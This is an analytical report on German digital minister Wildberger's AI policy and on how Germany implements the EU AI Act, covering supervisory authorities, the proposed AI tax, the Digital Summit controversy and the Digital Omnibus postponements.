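The state can speed up permits, but private companies will have to build most of the data centres, and towns must be willing to host them. German tax law discourages towns from doing so. Municipalities share a company's trade tax in proportion to the wages it pays in each. If a company pays €50 million in wages and only €1 million of that at its data centre, the town that provides the land and puts up with the construction gets 2% of the tax base. In July 2026 the coalition agreed to change the rule for data centres. Wildberger depends on others here too. In a speech in April, he thanked the ministries for economics, research and the environment for their contributions to the strategy (Bundesregierung, 2026).

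European capability is the vaguest of the four parts. In September 2026 Wildberger told Peters (2026) he was shocked that Germany was only now waking up to its dependence on American technology companies (*Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig*). Earlier that month, at the IFA electronics fair, he defined digital sovereignty as freedom of choice, meaning the ability to test technologies, change suppliers, set standards and say no (Bundesregierung (2026)). He does not want to shut out American companies.

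This definition is sensible, but it sets no target and is hard to apply. For example, Aleph Alpha, the German developer whose worries about regulation helped shape the German government's position in 2023, now belongs to the Canadian company Cohere. Germany has a technology alliance with Canada, so this could count as a gain in reliable partners, but Germany has also lost an independent supplier.

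### Growth, jobs and the AI tax

Wildberger expects strong growth from AI. In a dpa interview published by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (1 December 2026), he called growth rates beyond the four or five per cent in forecasts "totally realistic", without saying whose forecasts he meant. He said this would require companies and authorities to use AI far more than they do now, and thought it could then create many jobs. Such growth would be a very large change, since the German economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024.

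Wildberger acknowledges that AI will also destroy jobs. Basic Tutorials' *Digital Minister Wildberger* summarises an interview with *Bild am Sonntag* in which he named programmers and call centre workers as directly at risk. In December he was more worried about young people's entry into work. He called it the greatest social challenge of the AI age and a "task for a generation", because firms in some industries were already hesitating to hire where machines did certain tasks better. He asked for new concepts and "a different contract", but did not say what the contract should contain.

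He had briefly suggested paying for the transition with a tax on AI revenue. "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he told *Der Tagesspiegel* in an interview published on 13 October 2026, adding that the money could finance the restructuring and that this was "also my approach". The tax was to pay for retraining and new jobs, for instance in skilled trades and nursing. Wildberger also said that companies must pay taxes in Germany where growth and value arise there. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026) documents the German wording and what followed.

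On the same day he told the broadcasters RTL and ntv that he wanted growth through AI and was "not talking about new taxes", though he did not rule out introducing one later. He told an audience of employers that Germany had enough taxes, and he complained that the debate had oversimplified his statement. By 24 November he regarded an AI tax as a long-term option at most, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

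His complaint is only partly convincing. The remark about paying taxes in Germany could refer to the old problem of foreign platforms booking their profits elsewhere, which would not require a special tax on AI. But the first sentence is clearly a call to tax revenue rather than profit. Under a 3% revenue tax, for example, a developer with €100 million in sales and €110 million in costs would owe €3 million despite making no profit. He never named a rate, a tax base or a date, and the finance minister is responsible for tax law.

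Cornelißen objects that nobody could separate AI revenue from other software revenue once most programs contain a model, and that the tax would also apply to Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two European developers whom Wildberger had praised in the same interview. He would prefer a levy on a company's wages and profits together. Social contributions are now about 42% of gross wages, while none are due on software, so a company that automates a job saves its half of the contributions as well as the wage. Cornelißen explains the problem better than Wildberger does, but concedes that profits are easier to move abroad than payrolls.

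In December Wildberger argued for first using AI to create growth, then using that growth to help people through the transition. He rejected the debate about a basic income as premature for the same reason. By his own account, however, young people are already finding it harder to get hired, while the growth has yet to come. His approach leaves open who will help them in the meantime.

### What he says about dangers

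Wildberger has said much less about the dangers of the most capable models than about their benefits. At the Digital Summit he said cyberattacks were his greatest worry, and demanded "clear limits, human control and independent tests" for AI systems that act autonomously. In December he added that such systems change the reach and speed of attacks, and mentioned the manipulation of networked refrigeration in supermarkets. He proposed the conventional remedy that citizens and companies close known security gaps in their own systems.

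According to dasTECHNO, whose report draws on *Handelsblatt* and heise, he also told the summit that Germany had set up its own AI safety institute, which would work with Canada. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so the name does not make clear whether the institute will mainly study hacking or also how AI models behave. To test the leading models independently, the institute would need access to them, which would require either the developers' consent or help from the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

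In the December interview, Wildberger complained that Germany was using AI too slowly, and he did not discuss calls to slow the development of frontier models. He had opened the summit with the same complaint, warning, "We underestimate what is coming." He used this warning to argue for more speed, though it could also support more caution. According to heise online, he can discuss the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, so he presumably knows the case for slowing down.

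### The Digital Summit and "Team Ja"

The summit took place in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026 under the motto "Shaping AI: safe, sovereign, competitive". In his keynote on the second day, Wildberger divided people into "Team Ja" (yes) and "Team Nein" (no) and invited everyone to join him in Team Ja. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, reports that he counted as Team Nein people who point to AI's risks or ask whether it does what its makers promise.

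Civil-society groups objected to the tone and the guest list. According to Menhard, the organisers either did not invite them or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, said the discussion left out questions such as how easily people can reach an authority online and whether it protects their privacy. He said chief executives on a publicly funded stage should not be the main people answering the question of who benefits from AI. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, thought it right for politicians to steer the subject, but found the discussion largely empty and without a positive vision for society. She argued that only open-source models and applications give users full control.

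Horstmann represents companies that would profit from such a policy, but her point fits Wildberger's own definition of sovereignty, because it is easier to change suppliers when the model is open. Menhard's complaint that nobody explained "sovereign AI" is also fair, because freedom of choice does not settle whether a model must come from Europe or whether an open model from anywhere would do. But she goes too far in suggesting that the minister's personal ties to OpenAI's Sam Altman, which the watchdog LobbyControl had documented, explain the summit's gaps. Those ties deserve scrutiny, but Wildberger wants the state to buy European models, which does not obviously serve OpenAI.

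The division into teams is hard to defend by Wildberger's own standards. At the opening he had demanded independent tests, which check whether a system does what its maker promises.

Six months earlier, at re:publica, a conference on digital society, he had admitted that he did too little to talk to civil society groups in his first year and promised to do better, as heise online's *Wildberger* reports. Critics there had attacked SPARK, the ministry's project for open-source AI modules. After the summit, he repeated in the dpa interview that Germany had to become friendlier to technology again. This responds to the criticism that there was too much enthusiasm, but not to the criticism of the guest list.

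### Products and political design

heise online's review of his first year comes to a similar conclusion from a broader view: Wildberger runs a state product agency, and political design is missing. He promises things with dates, above all a digital identity wallet for 2 January 2027, and wants people to judge him by them. He is less at ease with questions of principle. On data protection, for example, he stresses its importance without making clear whether he means people's control over their data or only its security. The review also warns that he overrides some of the checks that slow ministries down but prevent trouble later.

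Wildberger implies that sovereignty and reform consist of concrete capabilities, and that voters will trust a state that delivers. This view has some merit, since Bär's 111 measures show how little a list of intentions can achieve. He also has at least some political programme, since he often calls for fewer rules for AI in industry. But the tax affair supports heise's verdict, because he raised a real question about who should pay for the transition and dropped it within a day.

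### Speeches and interviews as evidence

Early in his time as minister, Wildberger kept closely to speech manuscripts that his ministry wrote and he revised at weekends, according to heise online.

A minister is responsible for the speeches he gives, even if someone else drafted them, so Wildberger's speeches are good evidence of official targets and promises. They are weaker evidence of how he reasons or which arguments persuade him.

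Interviews are a better guide to his own thinking because a journalist can ask follow-up questions, but German newspapers usually let politicians approve their quotations before printing them. If *Der Tagesspiegel* did so in October, Wildberger or his staff had a chance to reconsider the sentence about taxing AI revenue.

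## How Germany puts the EU AI Act into practice

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so a company has the same duties in Germany as in Spain. But each state decides who checks that companies obey. By 2 August 2025, each state had to lay down rules on fines and name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which authorises the testing bodies that examine certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Germany missed this deadline by almost a year. Every state must also provide a regulatory sandbox, a test environment in which companies develop AI under an authority's guidance.

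### From Wissing's plan to Wildberger's act

The economics and justice ministries were responsible for the implementing law in 2024, so Wissing could only argue for his preferred supervisor, the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways. After the coalition collapsed, no bill reached the Bundestag before the election. When the BMDS took over in May 2025, it had less than three months left to meet the EU deadline.

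The ministry's first draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2025), dates from 11 September 2025, after the deadline had passed. The cabinet approved a revised version on 11 February 2026. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge gives the date as 10 February, but Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and Heuking (2026) both give 11 February, a Wednesday, the day the cabinet usually meets.

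Wildberger presented the bill to the Bundestag on 20 March, and the digital committee heard ten experts three days later. The Bundestag passed an amended version on 11 June. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had objected to much of the bill in March but cleared it on 10 July. The KI-MIG took effect on 29 July 2026.

### Who supervises what

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) names quite a few other authorities, and makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever it does not name one of them.

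| AI system | Responsible authority |
|---|---|
| Most systems in companies, for example for hiring or training | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices or toys | The authority that already supervises the product |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as credit scoring | BaFin, the financial supervisor, in most cases |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority under state law |
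| AI that state or local public bodies use | An authority under state law |
| High-risk AI for federal policing, border control and asylum, and for justice and elections | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |

The chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. It takes no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year. Its staff answer only to its members while working for the chamber. For these sensitive uses, the AI Act requires a data protection authority or an equally independent body. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the government decided against the data protection authorities because they interpret the law differently, their jurisdictions are fragmented and they would compete for scarce AI specialists.

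The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber meets the EU's conditions, and the Left party objected that the same people would lead both the chamber and the agency. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and found no breach of EU law. The ban on instructions is clear, but the BMDS supervises the same officials in the rest of their AI work, so it is understandable that critics want a separate body.

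A less noticed exception covers federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is using AI that breaks the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can act. If the two do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and would then be checking its own administration.

The Bundesnetzagentur also receives complaints about any AI system, forwards them where necessary and tells complainants which authority is responsible. It runs a coordination centre for the other authorities, an advice service and at least one sandbox, to which small companies, start-ups, universities and research institutes have priority access. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside the sandbox must submit a plan, and has permission if it hears nothing within 30 days. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) praises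 this rule as a strong signal against delays, but it may also allow tests to go ahead when the authority has not had time to read the plan.

The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) plans 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, about 33 of them for specialist work, and 26 at three other federal bodies. The government estimates that the administration's annual costs will be €49 million, with the states and municipalities bearing two thirds. It puts their one-off costs at €28,000, or €1,750 per state. The Bundesrat replied that this did not reflect reality.

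The AI Act itself sets the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for failures such as withholding documents from an authority or not explaining a decision to the person affected. It rules out fines against public authorities.

### Three cases

If a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, this is a high-risk use, and the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for supervising it. The same would apply if the buyer were a bank, because hiring is not directly connected with a bank's financial business, as Bundesregierung (2026) explained to the Bundesrat. BaFin would supervise the software the same bank uses to assess borrowers. If a city used the ranking software to fill its own posts, an authority chosen by its state would supervise it. The developer may therefore have to deal with several authorities about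 one program. Rejected applicants do not have to work out which authority is responsible, because the Bundesnetzagentur accepts all complaints.

If a scanner has built-in AI that marks possible tumours, the authority that already supervises its manufacturer under medical-device law, normally a state authority, also checks the AI. The government's approach makes good sense here because the risk of missing a tumour depends on both the scanner and the software, and one inspector can judge them together. If the authority lacks AI expertise, it can ask the Bundesnetzagentur's centre for help.

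Of the three cases, facial recognition by the police can affect people's rights most severely, but the supervisor has the least power over it. If the Federal Police search video recordings for a suspect's face, the chamber supervises the system. If the Bavarian police use the same software, Bavaria's designated authority does. The chamber can examine the system's accuracy and documentation, but it may not review whether the police were entitled to use it in a particular case, and it cannot fine them. Before it takes measures against a law enforcement authority, it must let the body that oversees that authority comment. It can skip this step in an emergency with other public bodies, but not with the police.

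### What Parliament changed

The coalition's amendments left this division of responsibilities almost unchanged. They allowed the coordination centre to offer training and recommendations for inspections without waiting for a request, and provided for a committee in which federal and state authorities discuss real cases. Both the recommendations and the committee's discussions are non-binding. The amendments also created a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for the AI of insurance and loan brokers.

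Parliament also added two evaluations of the new structure, one within 18 months and another within three years. The SPD presented the early date as an improvement. In a separate resolution, the Bundestag asked for indicators of how useful the Bundesnetzagentur's advice is, and the digital committee promised to consult outside experts every six months.

Among the opposition parties, the AfD and the Greens voted against the bill in committee and the Left abstained, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The AfD objected to what it saw as a bloated bureaucracy spread over six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens thought supervision was too weak and underfunded, and complained that the coalition had hardly taken up the experts' advice. They proposed an independent advisory board and binding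 deadlines for handling complaints, but the committee rejected their motion.

### What Wildberger means by innovation-friendly supervision

In *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, Wildberger (2026) told the Bundestag about a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20% more efficient. He said her first customer was American because the legal framework there was faster and implementation simpler. The story illustrates what Wildberger wants to avoid, but it is weak evidence against the AI Act, which normally imposes hardly any duties on software that only makes production more efficient.

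He uses "innovation-friendly supervision" to mean that Germany adds no duties to those in EU law, that companies keep dealing with the authorities they know, and that the supervisor also advises them and lets them test products. He promised no expensive "gold-edged solution" and no new "AI super-authority". He did not want to give up safety, which he called Germany's moat.

Whether the existing product authorities are the right ones to supervise AI depends on the field. They know their products, but many of them know little about AI. The Bundesrat wanted to move the supervision of AI in products to the Bundesnetzagentur so that the federal government and the states would not both have to build up the same expertise. It was also worried about the banned practices, which product authorities have to police in their own fields. An inspector who checks whether a doll contains toxic plasticisers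 would also have to judge whether a talking doll manipulates children. The federal government prefers a single authority for each product and offers the coordination centre's help. That is reasonable for companies if the centre has enough staff to help everyone who asks.

The government also considered a single authority for all AI. It rejected the idea mainly because the process could not be completed before the EU's deadline, but the cabinet approved the bill six months after that deadline. Wildberger made a better argument in the Bundestag when he said that centralisation has to be compatible with the constitution. The states run their own administrations, and the federal government cannot simply take over their supervision.

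The claim that one coordinator will prevent contradictions is the least convincing part of the concept. The Bundesnetzagentur's centre is supposed to work towards uniform answers to legal questions, but it can't impose them. The Bundesrat gave the example of tax software, which the states develop jointly, with one state programming it and all of them using it. Up to 16 authorities could now assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment in the state that programs the software should count for all, and the government promised to consider this, but the final act contains no such rule.

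The act also lacks the clause the Bundesrat wanted on treaties that would let states transfer supervision to the federal level. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) nevertheless stated on the day the act took effect that states may delegate powers to it. The problem will shrink if many states do so. Otherwise, the coordinator will be in much the same position as Bär was in the Chancellery, able to convene the others but not to decide for them.

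Business associations were friendlier but had similar worries. The president of Bitkom, the digital industry association, called the model pragmatic but warned that responsibilities were widely spread. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* welcomes the central role of the Bundesnetzagentur and calls for supervision to be built up quickly. TÜV companies earn money by testing products, so they have an interest in strict checks, but authorities without staff cannot protect honest manufacturers from competitors who break the rules.

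Wildberger largely kept his promise not to add duties. According to the bill, companies will have no extra compliance costs, because their duties follow from the AI Act itself. But this calculation leaves out the costs for a company that has to explain the same software to three authorities. Adding nothing is also a political choice where the AI Act gives member states some freedom. For example, Germany could have allowed fines against public authorities but decided not to.

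### The Digital Omnibus and the duties that apply now

While his ministry prepared to enforce the AI Act, Wildberger was trying to change it. In the March speech he said the government absolutely wanted improvements at EU level and was pressing for them in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

The resulting regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. It postpones the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The regulation also makes it easier to process personal data for bias detection, adds new bans and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

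The Omnibus's changes for machinery may matter most to German industry. It takes machines off the list of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. This is close to the lighter rules for industry that Wildberger had called for, but it is unclear how much he influenced the result, since 27 governments and the European Parliament were involved.

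The extra time helps companies, which need technical standards to know how to comply. It also helped the German government, because the Bundesnetzagentur would otherwise have had to start supervising high-risk uses four days after receiving its powers. But job applicants and borrowers have to wait 16 months longer for protection. The Left had asked the government to oppose any postponement.

The new dates also limit what Parliament's first evaluation can assess. It is due by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the duties for hiring, credit and policing begin and before those for medical devices do. It can assess whether the authorities cooperate, but hardly how well they supervise high-risk systems.

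The following is the position in December 2026, using the new dates from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an overview by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

| Rules | Date of application | Who enforces them in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Since February 2025; new bans since 2 December 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur or the authority for the field |
| General-purpose models | Since August 2025 | European Commission |
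| Disclosure duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | Since August 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur or the authority for the field |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | Since 2 December 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur or the authority for the field |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | From 2 December 2027 | Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin, the chamber or a state authority |
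| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | The authority for the product |

### The first months

The Bundesnetzagentur's president, Klaus Müller, introduced his agency in July as an "enabler" for everyone who works with AI, and so far it seems to have spent more time advising than punishing. No German authority is publicly known to have imposed a fine or sales ban under the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the duties that would give the authorities the most work do not apply yet.

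Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. The blog's publisher sells data protection advice and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is correct for the retailer with the ranking software, because the General Data Protection Regulation is a rejected applicant's best legal protection until December 2027. The chamber must submit its first report to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027.
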